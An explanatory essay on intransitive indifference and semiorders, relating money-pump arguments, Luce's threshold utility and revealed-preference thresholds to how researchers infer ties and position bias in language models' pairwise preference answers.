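# Intransitive indifference in language models: do semiorder preferences make an agent exploitable?

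## Preference, indifference and the money pump

In decision theory, an agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. Preferences that break this rule are intransitive. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued that intransitive preferences are irrational because a trader who knows about them can lead the agent through a series of exchanges, called a *money pump*, that leaves it with what it began with and less money. The argument is now relevant to large language models because they regularly give intransitive answers when researchers ask them to compare options in pairs.

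In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six smaller language models compare essays that tenth-grade students had written about software that detects emotions in faces. They gave the models marking criteria, such as a well-supported point of view and accurate use of the source text, and asked which of two essays was better overall. Each model judged each pair twice, with the order of the essays reversed the second time. If the model picked the same essay both times, it had a preference, and if its choice changed with the order, the result amounted to a tie. In many groups of three essays, a model tied the first with the second and the second with the third, yet preferred the first to the third.

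The best-known version of the money pump argument does not settle whether such a model can be exploited, because it starts from a different kind of intransitivity.

### Asking a model for its preferences

*Pairwise preference elicitation* means inferring an agent's preferences by asking it to compare two options at a time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used it to study the values of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model saw two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and was told to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and converted the counts into a probability that the model chooses one over the other. Because 500 descriptions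 make 124,750 pairs, they tested only the pairs likely to be most informative.

Questions of this form are *forced choices*. The model cannot answer that the options are equal, so the researcher always has to infer a tie. Brocai and Becker infer one from a flipped verdict. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which studies models that grade other models' responses, instead counts a result as a tie when the judge favours one response with a probability between 0.475 and 0.525.

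Swapping the order of the options guards against *position bias*, a model's tendency to pick the option listed first (or second) whatever its content. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on trade-offs between moral principles. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, changing the order of presentation altered how the principles ranked or whether they formed a consistent ranking at all. If a question is asked in only one order, the answer may reflect the layout of the prompt more than any preference.

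Even with this precaution, the method collects *stated* preferences, which are the model's answers to questions. An agent may act differently when it has something to lose. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) faced a version of this problem with people, and thought it best to treat a preference as a lasting disposition, with each choice as evidence for it. A model that calls one essay better is judging its quality, and a trader could profit from that judgment only if the model also acted on it in exchanges. Even so, "better than" and "preferred to" do not seem to differ in their structural properties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

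### Strict preference, ties and gaps

An agent *strictly prefers* A to B, written A ≻ B, when it ranks A above B and would choose A over B. It is *indifferent* between them, written A ~ B, when it ranks neither above the other and treats them as tied. It *weakly prefers* A to B, written A ≽ B, when it considers A at least as good as B, which covers both cases.

By definition, an agent that strictly prefers A to B does not also strictly prefer B to A. If A ties with B, then B ties with A. Every option ties with itself, and no pair is both a strict preference and a tie. Transitivity is a further condition that involves three options rather than one or two, and an agent can violate it while satisfying all the others.

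An agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, it either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. If it does neither, it has a *preferential gap*. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a person who cannot compare an apple and an orange because their qualities are so different. Some gaps close with more information or thought, but others may never close, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

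A gap looks much like a tie from the outside, since the agent might pick either option in both cases. Gustafsson distinguishes them with a *souring*, a version of an option that is worse in one respect, such as requiring a small payment, and otherwise the same. Suppose the apple now costs a cent. A person who was indifferent should take the orange, because the apple is now slightly worse, while a person with a gap may still prefer neither. The test works less well on an agent that overlooks small differences, because one cent may be too little to break a genuine tie.

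Forced-choice data alone do not distinguish a tie, where the model is indifferent between two options, from a gap, where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. A model that picks each option half the time might have either. By the standard definition, an agent with many ties can still have complete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues nonetheless use a model's decisiveness as one proxy for completeness, on the view that a less indifferent model has more complete preferences.

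### Three kinds of intransitive triad

Full transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C, where ≽ means weak preference. Weak preference includes both strict preference and indifference, so the rule applies to each of them and to combinations of the two.

- Strict–strict: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.
- Strict–tie: if A ≻ B and B ~ C, then A ≻ C; likewise, if A ~ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.
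- Tie–tie: if A ~ B and B ~ C, then A ~ C.

With three options and no missing comparisons, each of the three pairs can have a preference in either direction or a tie, which makes 27 possible patterns. Thirteen are transitive, and the other fourteen belong to three types.

| Type | Pattern | Parts that fail | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triad | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | Strict–strict | A job candidate goes by rank when two salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart. |
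| Mixed triad | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C | Strict–strict and strict–tie | The same candidate finds that the largest difference in salary exactly makes up for the difference in rank. |
| Tie triad | A ~ B, B ~ C, A ≻ C | Tie–tie and strict–tie | A coffee drinker with a sweet tooth cannot taste one lump of sugar more or less, but can taste two. |

Two of the fourteen patterns are cyclic, six are mixed and six are tie triads. The essays in the opening case form a tie triad, a pattern that Brocai and Becker call inequality non-transitivity.

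The tie triad breaks the strict–tie rule as well as the tie–tie rule. B ties with A, and the agent strictly prefers A to C, so the strict–tie rule requires the agent to strictly prefer B to C, but the agent does not. The triad still satisfies the strict–strict rule. Logicians call preferences *quasi-transitive* when strict preference is transitive, whether or not ties are.

The coffee example can be extended to any number of cups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but one who likes coffee unsweetened clearly prefers the first cup to the last. An ordinary limit on taste is enough to produce this pattern. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce used coffee and sugar in 1956 to introduce the *semiorder*,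 a model in which an agent has an ordinary utility scale and a threshold below which differences in utility do not affect its preferences.

A small change to the example produces a cycle. In another of Gustafsson's cases, a drinker chooses among cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar and, to limit sugar intake, prefers the cup with less sugar whenever two taste alike. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two and two to three, but prefers three to one, because that difference is large enough to taste and the drinker likes sweet coffee. The tie-breaking rule has turned a tie triad into a cyclic triad. The same could happen to a language model that settled close calls between texts by a side feature such as length, so the harmless-looking tie triad is closer to the notorious cyclic triad than it appears in the table.

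### The dean and the three contracts

The classic money pump exploits cyclic preferences among three options. Davidson and colleagues published the first example in 1955 and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. In their example, a cynical department head takes $25 at a time from a job candidate called Mr. S. Gustafsson retells the story with a dean who charges $20.

A dean has three contracts to offer a candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the higher rank is worth more than $500 in salary, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. Each judgement is reasonable on its own. The candidate starts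 with contract A.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Preference behind the trade | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C ≻ A | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | B ≻ C | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | A ≻ B | $60 |

After the third trade the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. The preferences have not changed, so the dean can offer C again.

The scheme depends on two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a stamp collector who pays ten cents a swap. First, the options can be combined with money, so that the candidate can rank "contract C and $20 less" like any other option. Second, at every step, the preferred option is worth some amount above zero to the candidate, regardless of what the candidate has already paid. Gustafsson defends the second assumption by arguing that a strict preference always has some margin, however slim, so the agent should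 be willing to give up at least a little for it. Without that assumption, an agent could escape the scheme by refusing to pay for anything.

The candidate also treats each offer as if it were the last. A candidate who knew the whole plan could stop at C. Gustafsson therefore finds the simple version unconvincing and constructs others against agents with foresight. Those versions also rely on the cycle.

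### What the pump leaves open about ties

The candidate pays for each trade in the dean's scheme because of a strict preference for what the dean offers. In a tie triad, where A ~ B, B ~ C and A ≻ C, the agent has a strict preference in only one trade, so it will pay something to swap C for A. To complete the cycle, the trader must then get the agent to swap A for B and B for C. The agent is indifferent in both swaps, so it may accept or refuse them, and it has no reason to pay for either. Gustafsson accepts that the pumps for cyclic triads do not work on tie triads or mixed triads, and adds further principles to deal with them.

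Davidson and colleagues had a second objection to cycles, which also doesn't apply to the tie triad. On their account, a rational choice is one where the agent prefers no other option to the one it chooses. Mr. S. has no such option, because for each of the three jobs there is another he prefers. An agent with a tie triad has two, A and B, because it prefers nothing to either of them.

Davidson and colleagues therefore argued separately about ties, using an example without any payment. In a long row of options, each ties with the next, although the first is better than the last. They wrote that a man who believes neighbouring options are equivalent will exchange the first for the last in a series of equal swaps, which contradicts his belief that the first is better. The claim that he will make the swaps is weak. He has no objection to any one of them, but he has no motive either, and if he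 can see where the row ends, he has a good reason to keep what he has. The argument does show that a person who treats every tie as full equality of value, and swaps freely on that basis, can lose something he values.

The gap matters because of the *coherence argument*, which writers on the subject use to derive a prediction about advanced AI from money pumps. They argue that agents with intransitive preferences can be exploited and that highly capable agents will not remain exploitable, so highly capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns a number to each outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Its preferences are therefore fully transitive, including ties. A model whose only departure from transitivity is the tie triad falls short of this standard, but the dean's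 scheme gives it no reason to change.

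## Luce's semiorder: utility with a threshold

In Luce's semiorder, an agent strictly prefers x to y exactly when x's utility exceeds y's by more than a fixed threshold. Indifference need not be transitive, but strict preference always is, so the dean's scheme has no cycle of strict preferences to exploit.

### Bread, cheese and coffee

In the 1930s, the economists John Hicks and Roy Allen based the theory of consumer choice on indifference curves. An indifference curve collects all the bundles of goods a consumer considers equally good. Such curves make sense only if indifference is transitive, an assumption that W. E. Armstrong, an English economist who had studied psychology at Cambridge, rejected in 1939. Armstrong described a consumer who starts with a combination of bread and cheese and replaces one with the other a little at a time. The consumer may be indifferent at every step and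 still end up with a combination that is clearly better or worse than the first. In a 1950 article, Armstrong attributed this to "the imperfect powers of discrimination of the human mind". Aggio (2025) traces the history of his argument in *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha*.

Luce borrowed the idea of a threshold from experimental psychology, where the *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. According to Weber's law, this change is a constant fraction of the starting level. Someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 would need 210 grams to notice a difference from 200.

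Some critics disputed the step from perception to preference. The economist Tapas Majumdar argued in 1957 that Hicks and Allen meant a different kind of indifference, in which a gain in one good exactly makes up for a loss in another. Such ties can be transitive even if a consumer cannot tell similar bundles apart. Armstrong replied that the consumer still could not say which of several nearly identical bundles belonged on the indifference curve. The psychologist Ward Edwards had objected in 1954 that a just-noticeable difference is a statistical concept. People detect a small difference on some trials and miss it on others, so there is no sharp threshold below which every difference counts as a tie.

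Luce knew about the statistical problem and chose a sharp threshold anyway. Aggio quotes his later view that such algebraic models probably describe the central tendency of a probabilistic process. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), Luce also let the threshold vary along the utility scale, as Weber's law would suggest. His version of the coffee example had 401 cups, with the sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube.

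Luce allowed indifference to be intransitive, but he thought that rationality requires strict preference to be transitive. He cited the statistician Leonard Savage, who said that finding a cycle in his own preferences would trouble him the same way as finding a contradiction in his beliefs.

### Three axioms and a utility scale

Luce's original definition had four axioms. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, reduced them to three, which must hold for any options w, x, y and z:

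- Irreflexivity: x ≻ x is never true.
- Intervality: if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- Semitransitivity: if w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Irreflexivity means that no option is better than itself. Intervality means that if A is better than B and C is better than D, then A is better than D or C is better than B. Semitransitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then any fourth option D is worse than A or better than C, so D cannot tie with all three.

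The axioms mention only preferences, but Scott and Suppes proved that they are equivalent to a utility scale with a threshold. If the set of options is finite and δ is any positive number, a relation ≻ is a semiorder if and only if there is a function u that gives each option a number such that

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

The size of δ is only a choice of unit, because multiplying δ and every utility by the same positive number leaves the preferences unchanged. Scott and Suppes set it to 1. The theorem also shows that one fixed threshold is enough for any finite semiorder. If the agent's sensitivity follows Weber's law, for example, a logarithmic scale turns equal ratios into equal differences.

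To prove the theorem, Scott and Suppes first derive a complete ranking from the preferences. They rank x at least as high as y if every option that beats x also beats y, and x beats every option that y beats. They then assign numbers from the bottom up, placing each option more than one unit above every option it beats and within one unit of every option it ties with. The axioms guarantee that such a number always exists.

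With infinitely many options, a utility function with a fixed threshold δ may not exist. Suppose each option in an endless series is strictly better than the one before, and one further option is better than all of them. Utilities in the series would have to rise by more than δ at each step, so they would eventually exceed any utility assigned to the further option. This problem doesn't arise in experiments, where the number of options is always finite.

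The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it had a utility scale and a threshold, whether or not it computes either. Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010) classifies this behaviour as bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for decisions by agents with limited ability to process information.

### Why strict preference cannot cycle

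Strict preference in a semiorder is transitive. Suppose an agent prefers x to y and y to z. Then u(x) > u(y) + δ and u(y) > u(z) + δ, so u(x) > u(z) + 2δ, and the agent also prefers x to z.

The same reasoning rules out cycles of any length. Suppose there were a cycle of n options, with x₁ ≻ x₂, x₂ ≻ x₃ and so on, until xₙ ≻ x₁. Each preference means a drop in utility of more than δ. Adding up the n inequalities round the loop gives

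u(x₁) > u(x₁) + nδ,

which is impossible because δ is positive. A semiorder therefore cannot contain a cyclic triad. It cannot contain a mixed triad either, because A ≻ B and B ≻ C put A more than 2δ above C, and the two cannot tie. The proof covers options that the agent ranks on a single scale, and some ways of judging bundles can still turn ties between their parts into a strict cycle.

Tie triads remain possible. Let the utilities of A, B and C be 1.5δ, 0.75δ and 0.

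| Pair | Difference in utility | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75δ | A ~ B |
| B and C | 0.75δ | B ~ C |
| A and C | 1.5δ | A ≻ C |

In a semiorder, we can infer the order of all three options from this pattern, including the pairs that tie. A beats C but B only ties with C, so A must have a higher utility than B. A beats C but only ties with B, so B must have a higher utility than C. If all three options had tied, we could not have inferred anything about their order. We still can't infer the exact utilities, since 1.2δ, 0.6δ and 0 would produce the same three answers.

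In *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (2016), Dziewulski proves a more general result about chains in which each option is either strictly better than the one before it or tied with it. A strict step raises utility by more than δ, and a tie lowers it by at most δ. The last option is therefore strictly better than the first if strict steps outnumber ties, and it still has higher utility if there are equally many of each.

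A loop ends where it began, so its total change in utility is zero. Any loop with a strict step must therefore contain more ties than strict steps. A cyclic triad has three strict steps and no ties, and a mixed triad has two strict steps and one tie, so both break this rule. A tie triad has one strict step and two ties, which satisfies it.

### Patterns that need four options

An agent's preferences may not form a semiorder even if its only intransitive triads are tie triads, because two patterns of four options break the axioms even though no three of those options do. Choices between sure sums and gambles can produce both patterns.

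Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, considers a person choosing among a gamble and two sure sums one dollar apart. For example, the sums might be $100 and $101, and the gamble might pay $50 or $200 with equal chance. The person prefers $101 to $100 but has no clear reason to choose between either sum and the gamble. If the person treats the unclear comparisons as ties, the result is a tie triad, which a semiorder allows.

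If a second gamble pays one dollar more than the first whatever happens, the person prefers it to the first but still ties each gamble with each sure sum. This is the *two-and-two* pattern, in which each of two pairs has a strict preference and every option in one pair ties with every option in the other. Each group of three options forms a tie triad. Yet the person can go from $100 to $101, then to the first gamble, then to the second gamble and back to $100. That loop has two strict steps and two ties, so the pattern violates intervality and no semiorder can contain it.

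Adding a third sure sum of $102 to the original three options, instead of a second gamble, produces the *three-and-one* pattern, which violates semitransitivity. The person strictly ranks the three sums but is indifferent between the gamble and each sum. In a semiorder, the strict rankings would require the utility of $102 to be more than 2δ above that of $100. But the ties would require the gamble's utility to be within δ of both, so the two could be at most 2δ apart.

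Scott and Suppes point out that to tell whether a finite set of preferences is a semiorder, one only has to check every group of four options. Checking groups of three is not enough, so a count of tie triads in a language model's answers cannot by itself show that the model has a threshold. The gamble example suggests a rival explanation, in which the person notices even a one-dollar improvement but cannot weigh a sure sum against a risk.

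### Thresholds that vary between options

The three-and-one pattern becomes possible if some options are harder to compare than others. An *interval order*, which the mathematician Peter Fishburn studied in 1970, gives each option its own threshold:

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ(y).

We can picture each option as an interval that starts at its utility and is as long as its threshold. An option beats another if its interval lies entirely above the other's, and the two tie if their intervals overlap or touch. In a semiorder, all the intervals can have the same length. In an interval order, the three sure sums could have short intervals, from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, while the gamble has a long one from 0 to 5. The gamble then ties with every sum, although the sums do not tie with one another.

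Interval orders don't always satisfy semitransitivity, but they do satisfy irreflexivity and intervality, so they exclude the two-and-two pattern. If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then one of w and y has an interval that starts at least as high as the other's, so it also beats the option that the other beats. Cycles are also impossible, because every strict preference requires a higher utility.

The two-and-two pattern is possible only if the threshold depends on both options in a comparison. In Koida's model, a person may need almost no difference in utility to choose between two sure sums, but a large difference to choose between a sum and a gamble. Strict preference remains transitive. The model also separates two reasons why an agent might fail to choose. If the threshold is finite, the agent cannot tell the options apart but could if the difference were larger. If the threshold is infinite, no difference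 would be large enough for the agent to choose, which corresponds to a preferential gap.

### A threshold on each attribute

All the models so far apply the threshold to an option's overall utility. If an agent instead applies it to one attribute and uses another attribute to settle close cases, strict preference can cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder* and illustrated it in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience, but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher score if the two scores are far enough apart, and the more experienced applicant otherwise.

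Suppose that the threshold is one point and that there are three applicants.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

X and Y differ by one point in intelligence, which does not exceed the threshold, so the employer goes by experience and prefers X. Y and Z also differ by one point, and the employer prefers Y for the same reason. But Z is two points more intelligent than X, so the employer prefers Z to X. The result is a cyclic triad: X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X.

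Despite its name, a lexicographic semiorder is not always a semiorder. On intelligence alone, the applicants form an ordinary tie triad, with Z above X and Y tied with both. Experience then breaks the two ties in the opposite direction, so the employer prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The no-cycle proof does not apply because the first two preferences do not come from differences above a threshold on a common scale. If experience had ranked the applicants in the same order as intelligence, there would have been no cycle.

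The dean's candidate, the classic victim of the money pump, follows the same rule and so has a threshold, but it applies only to salary.

Tversky also tried to produce such cycles in the lab. He offered Harvard undergraduates pairs of gambles from a series of five. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before it, but its probability of winning was 1/24 higher. The students saw the payoffs as numbers and the probabilities only as shaded sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. After a preliminary session with 18 students, Tversky selected the eight who seemed likely to be intransitive. Each of them chose 20 times from every pair over five weekly sessions.

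Six of the eight had intransitive majority choices, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose each gamble over the next in the series at least 75% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. In a separate test with 36 students, Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and the number who showed the pattern fell from 13 to 6. A threshold would explain this drop, because larger steps are harder to overlook.

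Tversky selected his participants, so the main experiment does not show how common the pattern is. Researchers also dispute whether it shows intransitivity at all. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concludes that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. The example of the three applicants still holds, because any agent that actually follows the employer's rule will have cyclic preferences.

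### Estimating a threshold from choices

A threshold can't be observed directly, and a large enough one can explain any set of choices, since an agent that is indifferent between all its options may choose any of them. It is therefore more useful to find the smallest threshold that fits the data. Dziewulski does this for consumers by extending a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967.

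Afriat considered a finite record of a shopper's purchases, with the prices and budget at the time of each. If the shopper bought one bundle when they could have afforded another, the purchase counts as evidence that they consider the first at least as good. If the other bundle was cheaper, the purchase is evidence of a strict preference, because the shopper could have bought that bundle and something more. Afriat proved that a utility function for a shopper who always wants a little more of something can explain the whole record exactly when this evidence contains no cycle with a strict preference in it. Economists call this condition the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP.

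A shopper spends $100 in each of two weeks. In the first week the shopper buys bundle a, although bundle b would have cost $95. In the second week prices have changed, and the shopper buys b, although a would have cost $95. The first purchase suggests that a is better and the second suggests that b is, so the purchases violate GARP.

A threshold can remove the contradiction. Dziewulski assumes that the shopper notices any increase in the size of a bundle by a factor of λ or more, and looks for the smallest λ that fits the choices. In the first week, $100 would have bought b⁺, a version of b that was about 5.3% larger. The shopper chose a instead, so b⁺ was not noticeably better than a, which means that u(a) ≥ u(b⁺) − δ. If the shopper can notice a 5.3% increase, b⁺ is noticeably better than b, so u(b⁺) > u(b) + δ. Together, these inequalities imply u(a) > u(b). The second week gives u(b)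 > u(a) by the same steps, and the contradiction returns. If the shopper can notice only larger increases, neither conclusion follows, so the estimate of λ is about 1.053.

To check Dziewulski's condition on longer records, one counts, for each purchase in a cycle, how many times the budget could shrink by a factor of λ and still cover the next bundle. The record fits λ if, in every cycle, these counts add up to less than the number of purchases.

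Dziewulski applied the method to supermarket scanner data on the food purchases of 494 households. Of these, 396 violated GARP, and their median λ was about 1.07, which means a typical household in this group would notice a bundle that was 7% larger. The method attributes every inconsistency to the threshold, so changes in taste or in who does the shopping would make the estimate too high.

Economists already had a common measure of such violations, the *critical cost-efficiency index*. It is the largest fraction to which one can scale down the shopper's budgets to make the contradictions disappear. For the shopper in the example it is 0.95, which economists usually take to mean that the shopper wastes 5% of the budget. In *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (2018), Dziewulski proves that the index equals one divided by the just-noticeable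 difference, in a model where the shopper has an interval order and may be more sensitive on some occasions than on others. An index of 0.95 can therefore describe either a shopper who wastes 5% of the budget or one who overlooks differences of up to about 5.3%.

The index and the semiorder estimate agree in this example, but not always. Suppose that b would have cost $90 in the first week and a would have cost $98 in the second. Scaling both budgets down to just under 98% removes the contradiction, so the index is 0.98 and the corresponding just-noticeable difference is about 2%. The semiorder estimate, with its fixed threshold, is about 5.4%. If the threshold were any smaller, the $10 left over after buying b in the first week would cover two successive noticeable improvements to b. The shopper's choice of a would then show that a was noticeably better than b, contradicting the choice of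 b in the second week.

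## How a language model's answers come to count as indifference

To test whether a language model's preferences form a semiorder, researchers need to know which options it is indifferent between. If the model is forced to choose one option each time, they have to infer indifference, and different methods of doing so can give different results for the same model.

Suppose a model compares essays X, Y and Z in pairs. It gives X a score of 2, Y a score of 1 and Z a score of 0, adds 1.5 to whichever essay the prompt lists first, and chooses the essay with the higher total.

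### One question, or the same question in both orders

If a researcher asks about each pair once and the model must choose one item, no pair ties. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses such forced choices for every pair of items in four datasets, including one of jokes. In the essay example, X beats Y by 3.5 to 1 when X comes first, but Y beats X by 2.5 to 2 when Y comes first. Asking only once, in either order, would show a strict preference.

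Models can also favor one letter when both options are identical. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, and some questions offered the same portfolio twice. A model without position bias would give each letter a probability of one half. Nine of the 12 put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one letter.

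If the researcher instead asks in both orders and counts a changed verdict as a tie, as Brocai and Becker do, X and Y tie. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to four small open models that compared search results. Human assessors had graded one passage in every pair as more relevant, yet the rule produced ties in 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. In about three quarters of these ties, the model gave contradictory answers in the two orders, each with a probability above 0.95.

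The number of ties depends heavily on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdict should reverse when the order is swapped, but it didn't in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, so the two-order rule counts it as indifferent between all the options.

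Some protocols remove these ties. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise picks a winner at random. This suits a tournament, which needs a winner, but it would turn a tie between X and Y into a strict preference chosen at random.

### Letting the model answer "equal"

A researcher can also offer a tie as a third answer. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) did this with three models in *The Format is the Filter*, and included 4,000 questions that compared a response with itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B called these a tie 95.8% and 99.6% of the time. Nemotron-30B did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise tended to pick the copy shown first.

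A model may rarely declare a tie even when it has the option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could answer "A", "B" or "TIE" and almost always chose "A" or "B". When it scored responses separately out of 100, it gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. Defining ties by equal scores can never reveal intransitive indifference, because two responses that each have the same score as a third also have the same score as each other.

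On questions about values, a model can choose a neutral answer much more often. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, its answers produced a ranking of the countries.

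In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict. The models could also give a neutral answer, either that both values were equal or that it depends. Neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of the total, depending on the model. The researchers left these answers out and ranked 16 values by how often each won the remaining comparisons. They then compared this ranking with one based on the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas.

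| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| In neither part | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only in the questions about values | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The improvement in the second row suggests that forcing answers to close questions had added noise to the ranking of values. In the third row, many models gave so many neutral answers to the dilemmas that few decisive choices remained for ranking their values. These comparisons exclude models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

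Leaving out neutral answers discards evidence that is useful for studying semiorders, because ties help to reveal the order of the options. Among neutral answers, "equal" expresses indifference, while "it depends" may reflect a preferential gap or a question with too little detail. Mahajan and colleagues combine these two answers when they report neutrality rates.

A model can also choose a neutral answer when a definite one is correct. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models incomplete rankings and asked whether one item ranked above another. Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise questions that the ranking left open, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the ranking did settle the question.

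### Repeated answers and internal scores

Repeated sampling measures how often a model chooses each option. To produce each word or part of a word, a language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible continuation. At the usual *temperature* setting of 1.0, it then draws one at random, with higher-scoring continuations more likely. If only "A" and "B" are possible and their logits differ by g, the higher-scoring answer has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

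Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked each question ten times at this temperature. Suppose the essay scores are logits. The model picks X about 92% of the time when X comes first and 38% of the time when Y does, for an average of 65%. Under a rule that counts only near-even splits as ties, such as those between 47.5% and 52.5%, this is a preference for X. If the bonus for coming first were 6 instead of 1.5, the average would be 50.3%, which the same rule counts as a tie. Averaging over both orders stops the bias from favouring either essay, but a strong bias can still hide the difference between them.

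The near-even rule also works badly with few samples. With 20 answers, ten in each order, only an exact 10–10 split counts as near-even. A model that always says "A" produces this split every time, while a model that chooses at random, which might seem the purest case of indifference, produces it only about 18% of the time.

Researchers can read an open model's logits directly. Buchanan and Foster do this for seven models and use both orders to remove the bias. In each order, they subtract the second option's logit from the first's, and they then halve the difference between the two gaps. For X and Y, the gaps are 2.5 with X first and 0.5 with Y first, so the corrected gap is 1, which equals the difference between the essays' scores. A corrected gap is almost never exactly zero, so this method produces hardly any ties unless the researcher sets a threshold below which a gap counts as a tie.

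For essays X and Y, the five methods give these results:

| Method | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice | The essay listed first wins | X ≻ Y or Y ≻ X, depending on the order |
| Both orders | The verdict changes | X ~ Y |
| "Equal" allowed | Depends on how the model uses the extra answer | The scores alone do not settle it |
| Repeated sampling in both orders | 65% of answers favour X | X ≻ Y |
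| Corrected logits | Gap of 1 in favour of X | X ≻ Y |

### "Always pick A" as a sign of indifference

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects are a strategy models have learned for conveying indifference, rather than just errors. They propose that a model with no preference, forced to choose a letter, settles on a placeholder such as "always pick A", so its verdict changes when the options are swapped.

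They noticed that when a model has no clear favourite, its answers tend to lean towards the same letter, often "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their example, GPT-4o picks a car over $1,000 and picks $10,000 over the car, whichever option is listed first. With $3,000 it answers "A" in both orders, which looks like indifference.

To test the idea, they fitted a utility model to each language model's choices. The utility model gives every outcome an average utility and some random variation, and predicts how often one outcome will be chosen over another. They fitted it once with answers averaged over both orders of the options and once without averaging, then checked the predictions against held-out comparisons. Averaging made the predictions markedly more accurate across a wide range of language models, which they call strong evidence that order effects indicate neutrality.

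The result supports averaging, but a position bias would explain it equally well. If the first option gets a fixed bonus, the bonus decides close comparisons and a large difference in utility outweighs it. Averaging over both orders cancels the bonus, so the fit should improve. The bonus would also explain the car example, as long as the difference in utility between the car and $3,000 is smaller than the bonus. GPT-4o might value one above the other and still answer "A" both times. The test also doesn't examine how the models acquired the habit, so it cannot show that they learned it as a way to express neutrality.

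The experiment by Khan and colleagues counts somewhat against the proposal. They asked about each pair of countries in both directions, so a habit of favouring one position would have cancelled out. If GPT-4o expressed indifference only by favouring one position, the countries should have come out roughly equal on the four-point scale, as they had on the five-point scale, but they came out ranked. A more direct test would be to offer "equal" on those pairs where a model's forced choice changes with the order, and see whether the model chooses it.

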